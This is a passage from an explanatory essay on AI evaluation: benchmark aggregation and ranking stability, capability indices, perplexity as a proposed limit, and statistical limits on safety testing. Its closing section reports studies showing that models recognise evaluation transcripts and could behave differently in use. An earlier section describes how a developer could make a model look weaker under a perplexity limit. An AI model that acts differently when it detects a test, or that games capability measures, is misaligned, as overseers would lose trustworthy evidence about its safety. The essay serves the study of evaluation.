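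For eleven suites that use mean win rate, they started with the top fifth of the models and searched for the weaker models whose addition would change the order most. The correlation with diversity was lower, at 0.61. In more than half of these suites, some model could move at least half the length of the table. However, seven of the eleven suites test image generators and cover only 26 models, so the top fifth is about five models and half the table is two places.

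Both searches look for the worst case, and no sensible tester would cut a benchmark's weight by 99% without a reason. But even if no benchmark on OpenLLM can lose more than half its influence, 13% of the pairs switch order in the worst case found, and one of the 100 models moves about 45 places.

Zhang and Hardt call this a trade-off between diversity and stability. A suite that repeats one benchmark many times is perfectly stable, but it tests only one thing. Adding different benchmarks makes the suite broader, but also makes the ranking depend more on the weights. Spreading a budget over many benchmarks still gives a more reliable result once someone has fixed the weights, though it can't establish which weights are right.

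The trade-off appears in existing suites but need not hold for every suite. For example, a model that is best on every benchmark stays first under any weights, however much the rankings of the other models differ between benchmarks. Stability also depends on which models are compared. SuperGLUE looks fairly stable in Zhang and Hardt's table of 28 models from its public leaderboard, but Dehghani and colleagues found it very unstable with their set of similar models.

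### When do majority votes give a consistent ranking?

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of votes. Real votes often follow a pattern, and Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns that make cycles impossible.

If each measure's ranking of the models counts as a vote, the votes are single-peaked when the models can be arranged in a line so that every ranking falls steadily on either side of its top model. On the MMLU subject of human aging, a newer version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest and an older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The older GPT-4 came second on both accuracy and speed, so it belongs in the middle of the line. It beats each of the other models on two of the three measures.

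With three models, the votes are single-peaked if at least one model never comes last. The older GPT-4 never came last on human aging. In the formal logic cycle, each of the three models came last on one measure.

Single-peaked votes always produce a winner because, when an odd number of measures are ordered from left to right by where their best models stand on the line, the middle measure's best model beats every other model. For instance, the middle measure and all the measures to its right rank that model above any rival to the model's left, and together these measures are a majority.

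The other two patterns are group-separability and near-consensus. Votes are group-separable if any set of models can be split into two groups so that each measure ranks one whole group above the other. For example, this happens when some models are both less accurate and slower than the rest. Votes are in near-consensus if any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models. With an odd number of measures, at least three, pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking under each pattern and meets Arrow's other conditions.

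Gordienko and colleagues checked 83 sets of models with 42 sets of measures. At least one pattern held on all 57 subjects in 46.5% of these combinations. Counting each subject separately gave nearly 200,000 cases. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random votes.

The average hides large differences between sets of measures. The table shows the results for three measures at a time, where efficiency means speed or length.

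| Measures | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The accuracy measures differ only in how strictly an answer must match the correct one, so two of them will usually agree and outweigh a measure of efficiency. The bottom row is a better guide to suites whose parts test different things.

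Consistent rankings also become rarer as the number of models grows. With three measures, they occurred in 98% of cases for three models but 80% for nine. With four measures and nine models, they occurred in 58%. Public leaderboards usually list far more than nine models.

A majority ranking can be consistent even if none of the patterns holds. The team also compared seven methods on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, using accuracy, training time and prediction time as criteria. Only four datasets fitted a pattern, but 40 had a consistent ranking, and on another 21 a single method beat all the others.

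They therefore recommend testing the majority results directly when no pattern holds. If there is no consistent ranking, testers can look for one system that beats every other. If none does, they can find the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it, and publish that group as a shortlist. On 18 of the remaining 19 OpenML datasets, the shortlist was smaller than the full set of methods.

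These rankings cover one subject at a time. To combine the 57 subjects, Gordienko and colleagues suggest choosing the most representative of the subject rankings, much as a median represents a set of numbers. They also tested how much each ranking depends on the particular questions by drawing new samples from the original questions. On average, the winner stayed the same in 87.1% of the samples and the entire ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

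### Which rules are easiest to game?

A developer can raise a model's rank on a leaderboard by training it on the test data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculate how many parts of a suite a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place.

On HELM's version of MMLU, the median across models was 16 of the 57 subjects under the arithmetic mean and 44.5 under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 parts and results for 4,507 models, the median was 13 parts under the arithmetic mean, 12 under pairwise majority and 22 under mean win rate.

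When scores are averaged, a very large gain on a few subjects can make up for ordinary results on the rest. Mean win rate limits this because no subject can contribute more than a first place. Under pairwise majority, a model that comes first on half of the parts can't lose to any rival, so 12 of 24 parts are usually enough.

The paper also proves that, under mean win rate, choosing the parts that take the least effort to train on is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because suites are small and a good choice may be easy to find.

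Mean win rate can still be gamed in some ways. The ranking depends on which other models are in the table, so a developer might gain a place by submitting extra models that push a rival down. An organisation that uses mean win rate should decide which models to compare before it sees the results.

### When to publish something other than a ranking

A single ranking is useful if readers share a purpose, someone can defend the weights, and the order stays the same under reasonable changes to the weights and the rule for combining scores. Otherwise, a partial order or a profile of scores by task is often more informative.

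A partial order ranks one system above another only if it does at least as well on every part of the suite and better on at least one. Other pairs stay unranked. In Sun's results, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 each do better than 24 of the other 25 configurations at all three levels, so they rank above those 24 under any weighting of the levels. The exception is GLM-5.2, which has the best score on business scenarios.

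One of these three therefore comes first, whatever the weights on the levels. Claude Opus 4.8 overtakes Kimi K3 only if basic skills get more than 45% of the weight, and the threshold is higher if combined skills get any weight. GLM-5.2 comes first only if business scenarios get more than about 86%. A reader who would never choose such weights can accept Kimi K3 as the leader on these results. However, GLM-5.2 beats Kimi K3 on business scenarios by only one task out of 60, and each configuration ran only once, so repeating the test may change even the partial order.

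A partial order ranks one system above another only if it scores at least as well on every benchmark. Adding benchmarks leaves more pairs unranked, because almost every system is better than its rivals at something. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, no model leads all nine evaluations, so a partial order can't rank any model above all the others.

A profile, which lists a system's score on each benchmark, suits readers with different needs. If a suite also tests for harms, testers can report separately whether each system meets a safety requirement and then rank only those that do.

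Profiles can also include direct comparisons. Lau and colleagues publish the average scores of their nine models alongside a grid showing how often each model beat each of the others. GPT-5.4 has a higher average than GPT-5.2 and outscored it on 70% of the jobs, so a bank that chose GPT-5.4 would usually get the better result. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much closer. One was ahead on 54% of the jobs, and they did well on different kinds of work. A bank choosing between those two would learn more from their results on the kinds of job it does than from their ranks.

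## Can one number stand in for a suite?

One number can show how AI has progressed over several years or distinguish two systems of very different ability. It is much less useful for choosing between similar systems or finding out whether a system has a particular skill. Researchers have proposed two such numbers. One is an ability score estimated from many benchmarks. The other, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026, measures how well a model predicts text and uses no benchmarks.

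### Why people want a single scale

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a single benchmark can't track progress for long. Different developers also report results on different benchmarks. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which cover only 10.3% of the possible configuration-benchmark pairs. If a ranking averaged each model's published scores, developers could raise a model's rank by reporting only easy benchmarks.

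A single scale makes sense if systems that do well on some benchmarks also do well on others. To test this, Lin and Lin estimated one ability for each model from some of the benchmarks, then checked whether it ranked the models in the same order as the benchmarks they had left out. The average rank correlation was 0.84 among models with at least three scores from a well-known suite of ten benchmarks, and 0.80 in a broader test. When they estimated ability from those ten benchmarks alone, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.77.

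### How item response theory joins benchmarks

Item response theory is a statistical method for comparing people who have answered different exam questions. It places the ability of the people and the difficulty of the questions on the same scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, applies it to AI, with models in place of people and whole benchmarks in place of questions. By Epoch AI's formula, model m's expected score on benchmark b is

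σ(α(b) × [C(m) − D(b)])

where C(m) is the model's ability, D(b) is the benchmark's difficulty and α(b) is its slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability, and it is usually gentler if the benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the known scores, and skips the missing ones.

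In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2.

| Model | Ability | Old benchmark (difficulty 120) | New benchmark (difficulty 140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 120 | 50% | Not tested (2% expected) |
| Q | 130 | 88% | 12% |
| R | 140 | Not tested (98% expected) | 50% |

P and R have no benchmark in common, but Q shares the old benchmark with P and the new one with R. Q's 88% on the old benchmark puts it 10 points of ability above P, and its 12% on the new one puts it 10 points below R. R is therefore 20 points above P.

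The result depends on the slopes. If the new benchmark had a slope of 0.1, the same scores would put R 20 points above Q and 30 above P. One model scored on both benchmarks isn't enough to estimate the slopes, so the comparison needs several.

In practice, the models scored on two benchmarks can provide only a weak link between them. Epoch AI's table for an older version of the index, whose newest models date from September 2025, lists five models with scores on both GSM8K and a harder set of mock AIME problems. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the mock AIME, so GSM8K was nearly too easy for them and the AIME problems nearly too hard. At a slope of 0.2, the difference between 1% and 7% corresponds to 10 points of ability, while the difference between 47% and 53% corresponds to about one. Luck on a few questions could therefore shift the link between these two benchmarks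 considerably. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty help, and that version of the index used 39 benchmarks.

An ability score also depends on which benchmarks go into it. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks to their data, the models moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights. The average fell to 0.63 when benchmarks with similar descriptions got less weight. These are small moves in a table of 354 configurations, but they show that the index also has an implicit task distribution.

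### What the same ability score can hide

Under the formula, a model with higher ability should do better on every benchmark, because every curve rises with ability. Real models often don't follow this pattern. In Epoch AI's table, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (without extended reasoning) both have an ECI of 138.07, but on the mock AIME problems Grok 3 scored 56% and Claude scored 36%.

A model with a lower ECI can also do better on a particular benchmark. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a small model trained for programming, has an ECI of 84.5, compared with 95.0 for Falcon-7B. But it scored 35% on GSM8K, while Falcon-7B scored 7%. Someone who used ECI to choose between them for help with school mathematics would have picked the wrong model.

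### How many dimensions do scores have?

If one ability explained everything, such exceptions would be mostly noise. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, provide some of the best evidence on this for agents. They ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 54 benchmarks with 6,627 tasks. They paired each model with a general scaffold, Terminus-2, and separately with one from its own developer, making 16 systems. Each system tried every task three times, and the experiment cost more than $300,000.

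The team used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between systems. This combination, called the first component, explained most of the variation in the benchmark scores. Scaffolds added one more direction of variation.

One component can dominate benchmark scores even if it explains much less of the variance in single-task results, because each benchmark score is an average over tasks. Suppose a general ability accounts for only 30% of the variance in each task's results and the rest is specific to that task. Averaging shrinks the specific part, so with 123 tasks (the average number per benchmark in the study), general ability would account for 98% of the variance in the benchmark score. A system's unusual failures and successes on individual tasks would largely cancel out, although they may matter to a user who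 needs one of those tasks done.

Shi and colleagues also looked for redundant benchmarks, and selected 12 such that each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with at least one of them. Tests of specialised work, such as FinanceAgent and LabBench, were hard to predict from other benchmarks, perhaps because all the tasks in such a test need the same special knowledge, so averaging across tasks doesn't cancel out its effect. Difficulty was a poor guide to which benchmarks added information. StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, was easy for these systems but still added information that the other benchmarks didn't.

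Sixteen systems are too few to show how many separate abilities the benchmarks measure. Their scores can vary in at most 15 independent directions, so the study couldn't have detected 20 abilities. With 16 independent systems, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9. The uncertainty is greater here because the systems come in pairs that share a model.

The choice of models probably also made the general factor look stronger. They range from GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, to Claude Opus 4.6, and a single factor would probably explain less of the variation among leading models alone. Similarly, shoe size is a good predictor of reading ability among schoolchildren of all ages, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it predicts very little among ten-year-olds. The analysis also couldn't have found a skill that none of the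 16 systems had, because scores on it would not have varied.

### Perplexity, a score without benchmarks

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare models by perplexity instead. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is called a base model. Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text that its developer kept out of training.

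Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees "I really like" and gives a probability to every possible next token, including "chocolate". If p(i) is the probability it gives to the correct token at position i, then over N tokens

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)

L is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and perplexity is e^L. Lower values of both are better. For example, a model that gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a log-perplexity of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. On average, its uncertainty is the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens.

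According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki supports the measure on the grounds that it has stayed the same for years while benchmarks saturated, and that new abilities have followed drops in its value. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to pass each one only after they have become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

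Perplexity still depends on the choice of task distribution. Each token of the held-out text is a small task scored by ln p(i), and L is the negative of the average score. OpenAI's text is its own internal source code. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.8 on code and 2.4 on web pages, while model B has 0.9 and 2.2. Model A has the lower overall loss only if code makes up more than two thirds of the text. If the text were completely random, the best possible model would give every token the same probability.

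The choice of text may matter less in practice. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all published after the models' training data ended. Perplexities on the three mixes were strongly correlated, though the correlation was sometimes weaker between individual datasets. This partly answers the worry that newer models in OpenAI's figures score better on code only because they train on more of it.

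Comparing losses across developers is harder. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that each company uses its own data and units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of their curves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If two models assign the same probability to a whole document, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token could be 0.90 and 1.00. Developers could largely solve both problems by using a common text and measuring loss per character.

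### Training that perplexity misses

Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), loss misses gains from later training, developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test, and a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning is the later stage in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results.

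The figures that oaoage gives for OpenAI's models show the first drawback. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI, which, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, combines internal and external benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 or o3, but a lower ability score than o1 or o3. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. According to KIberblick, Pachocki acknowledged that reasoning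 step by step makes models far more capable without lowering perplexity.

Gaming a limit is different from gaming a leaderboard, because the developer wants the model to look worse. Ivanov describes a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could be extremely capable. A developer could more subtly reserve 10% of the probability at every step for a token that never occurs. That would raise the loss by 0.105, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without changing how the model ranks the real tokens. An auditor with access to the model could catch this trick, but perhaps not a change to the training data that had a similar effect.

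Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%).

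If the same held for the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to them. The developers of the sampled models were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would have a reason to move that effort into reinforcement learning, which might raise progress at fixed perplexity above 52%. The sample is also small, and using only one company's models could change the estimate noticeably, though it stayed within the error bars.

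Perplexity describes the base model, while the ECI describes the finished system on a particular set of benchmarks. The two should differ when developers improve one stage of training and leave the other alone. The evidence from ability scores therefore doesn't show that they are the true measure and perplexity a poor approximation of it.

### Ability scales have no natural unit

Nobody can say whether the step from 130 to 140 on the ECI is as large as the step from 140 to 150. Part of the scale is arbitrary, since doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope would not change any expected benchmark score. In Epoch AI's table, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a score of exactly 130.00 and one version of GPT-5 has exactly 150.00, apparently because these two models fix the scale.

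That change is harmless, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but other changes are not. Suppose the best ability rises from 130 to 140 to 150 over two years, and someone replaces each ability C with 2^(C/10). The values become 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768. Progress that was steady on the first scale is now twice as fast in the second year as in the first. If the difficulties and the formula are adjusted to match, every expected benchmark score stays the same, so we can't tell from the scores which scale is right. The models keep the same order on both scales, but claims about how fast they are improving depend on which scale is used.

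This affects the common use of the index to measure how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Another Epoch AI analysis found a 90% acceleration on the index in April 2024 and compared it with a 40% acceleration that October in data from METR. METR tests AI systems and measures the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Progress appears to have sped up in 2024 on both scales, but by different amounts. Ivanov's 52% has the same weakness, because it compares two speeds on the ECI.

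METR's scale has a unit, time, but someone still has to pick the tasks and decide whether going from one hour to two is as much progress as going from ten to twenty.

Perplexity also has a mathematical unit, but equal falls in loss may not matter equally. Nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the minimum were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half.

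### When is one number enough?

An ability score is a good way to track how systems rank over years in which the benchmarks change. It can also predict a missing score well enough to help testers decide which benchmark to run next. Testers will probably learn little from a benchmark on which they expect a model to score 2% or 98%, unless they are looking for a surprise.

Comparisons on the index work best when the gap between models is large. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so o3 is clearly ahead. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval, from 142.6 to 147.3, overlaps with o3's, so a buyer choosing between those two should compare their scores on relevant work. Even models that tie on the index aren't necessarily interchangeable, as the 20-point gap between Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows.

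Perplexity is most useful to developers, who can measure it before they have turned a base model into a finished product. A sharp fall is an early sign that the finished model may have new abilities. That is a reason to test it more thoroughly, but it doesn't show which abilities to test for. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, a developer still has to test it on one.

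## What can a passed test suite prove about safety?

Passing a test suite can show that a system probably fails rarely on inputs like those tested, but not that it never fails. A pass guarantees nothing about other kinds of inputs.

Both limits matter more for safety than for capability. If one in a million of a system's answers helps someone make a poison, its average score barely changes, but the harm may outweigh the value of all its other answers. People who want to misuse a system also pick inputs that make it fail, and a random sample of ordinary requests may contain no such inputs.

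### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its deployment distribution, and testers draw n tasks from that distribution independently. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

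p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent tests show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the method rather than the particular system. If the true rate were 3/n or higher, at most about 5% of such runs of n tests would show no failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
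| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

The last column is the failure rate times the number of uses. A system with a billion uses a day could pass three million tests and still fail 1,000 times a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to show that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in expected failures.

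In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to existing safety benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, so a model that refuses them all has a failure rate below 0.57% on requests of that kind. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of passing all 520 tests. If the requests covered ten kinds of harm equally, each kind would have 52 tests, and the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 5.6%.

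Showing that one model is safer than another takes more tests. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Suppose a model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time. A clean run of 520 tests favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. But one failure in 520 also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures. For a catastrophic harm, the question is often whether the system can cause it at all. A single reproducible failure answers that question, which no number of clean tests can do.

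### What the rule assumes

The tests must be independent, but benchmark prompts often aren't. Many are variations on a few templates, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274, and the limit rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation.

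A failure rate also depends on what testers count. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal in four of 328 cases. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever any of its responses was bad, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Users would want to know the rate per response because they receive single responses.

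The tests must also be new to the system. If a developer finds a failure, retrains the model and reruns the same tests, the rule doesn't apply to the second run, because the retraining was meant to make the model pass them. The grader must detect failures reliably, since one that catches only half of them doubles the limit to 6/n.

Running three million tests is sometimes feasible. HELM made more than five times as many queries in 2022. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost per run, three million agent runs would cost about $5.5 million. It may be harder to find three million independent tasks that resemble real use, and to grade them accurately.

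### When real use differs from the test

If the deployment distribution is at total variation distance V from the test distribution, the system's average score can fall by at most V in deployment. With 95% confidence, its failure rate there is therefore at most about

3/n + V

If V is 0.01, a clean run of 300 tests gives a limit of 2%. Three million clean tests give 1.0001%, so testing 10,000 times as much only roughly halves the limit. To support a claim of one failure in a million, testers would have to show that V is below one in a million, which few, if any, could do.

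We can get a more useful limit by assuming instead that no input is more than k times as common in deployment as in the test. After n tests without a failure, the failure rate in deployment is then at most 3k/n. With k = 10, three million such tests support a limit of one failure in 100,000. Testers can lower k for dangerous requests by including them in the test more often than ordinary users would send them.

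Neither limit helps against an attacker who finds one prompt that works and keeps sending it. All of the attacker's requests then come from what Majumdar calls a cliff set, and the system fails every time.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. So the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but they are meant to represent attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

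Testers can instead attack the system themselves, a practice known as red teaming. How much evidence of safety a failed attack provides depends on how well the attacks distinguish unsafe systems from safe ones. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails to break a new system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of safe ones, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5.

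To estimate these rates, testers need reference models known to be safe or unsafe. Kaur reports that developers often build unsafe reference models but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against these models. If each prompt in a 100-prompt campaign builds on the last reply, the campaign counts as one trial, not 100.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers encountered these limits decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a required failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. Such software would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so seeing one failure would take an average of more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

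They also considered extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. For six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose a program has run for T hours without failing, and an observer has no other information about it. By their formula, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

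T / (T + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about one in 1,000.

Fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because those that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In one system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures to be confident in the fix. This problem is at least as serious for language models, since retraining one can change its answers to requests unrelated to the original failure.

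Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much other evidence, such as the developer's record, could add. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which is far from the certainty that flight software requires. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining evidence helps, but not enough to demonstrate the required reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

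### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

Language models have one advantage over flight software here. Testers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, and if they have access to its internals, they can calculate the probability of a particular answer. This lets them measure risks that have not yet led to a failure.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

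| Model | Single most likely answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would miss most of these failures. But another language model graded the answers, and with so many answers, even a low error rate could produce many false flags. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

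Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 answers. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The method's estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

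Each of these estimates applies to one exact wording. Rephrasing a question about spreading xenophobia raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. The team also used a random 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to accurately forecast the worst cases among the other 70%. But both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, so the team did not test the forecast on a new kind of request.

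In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test to forecast how risky the worst request in a larger set will be. They estimate the probability p that each request in the test produces the harmful behaviour, and fit a trend to the ten riskiest requests. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p for the riskiest one by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces the behaviour 0.1% of the time and the riskiest of 1,000 does so 1% of the time. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so the factor is two thirds. Applying it twice more gives a forecast of about 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

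The team tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the riskiest request, across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Such large ratios are less alarming because many of the probabilities were tiny.

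Such a forecast is a useful warning, but a much weaker guarantee than the rule of three. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold, while going from a few thousand test requests to billions of real ones requires about a millionfold. They also assumed that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when the distributions differ.

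Newer methods sample more efficiently or give tighter bounds. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model but devote more of the computation to partial answers that seem likely to become harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers the model towards harmful answers to raise the guaranteed minimum for their probability. A high minimum can prove that a model is dangerous, but a minimum near zero doesn't prove that it is safe.

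### When a model recognises the test

All these methods assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it can recognise a test and behaves differently, even realistic tasks won't show how it behaves in use. Suppose a model fails on 1% of real requests, recognises 90% of tests and never fails on those. Its failure rate in testing is 0.1%, and it has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. Only the 30 or so tests it doesn't recognise are informative, so the rule of three supports an upper limit of 10% on its failure rate in use, rather than 1%. If the model recognises every test, the results support no upper limit on that rate.

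Recent measurements show that leading models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. Among Anthropic's three models, the newer ones also came from larger lines, so size may explain some of their gain. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents, but it used different transcripts, so the two sets of scores don't show a trend.

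These scores also put a floor under V, since nobody can separate two distributions better than their difference allows. The floor is

V ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC))

An AUROC of 0.76 implies a V of at least 0.31, and 0.89 implies at least 0.53. With a V of 0.53, the limit 3/n + V stays above 53% however many tests a model passes. These figures apply only to the study's transcripts, which came from public sources and may not resemble any company's real traffic. Part of the difference comes from which model wrote the transcripts. The study also measures what models can recognise when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted.

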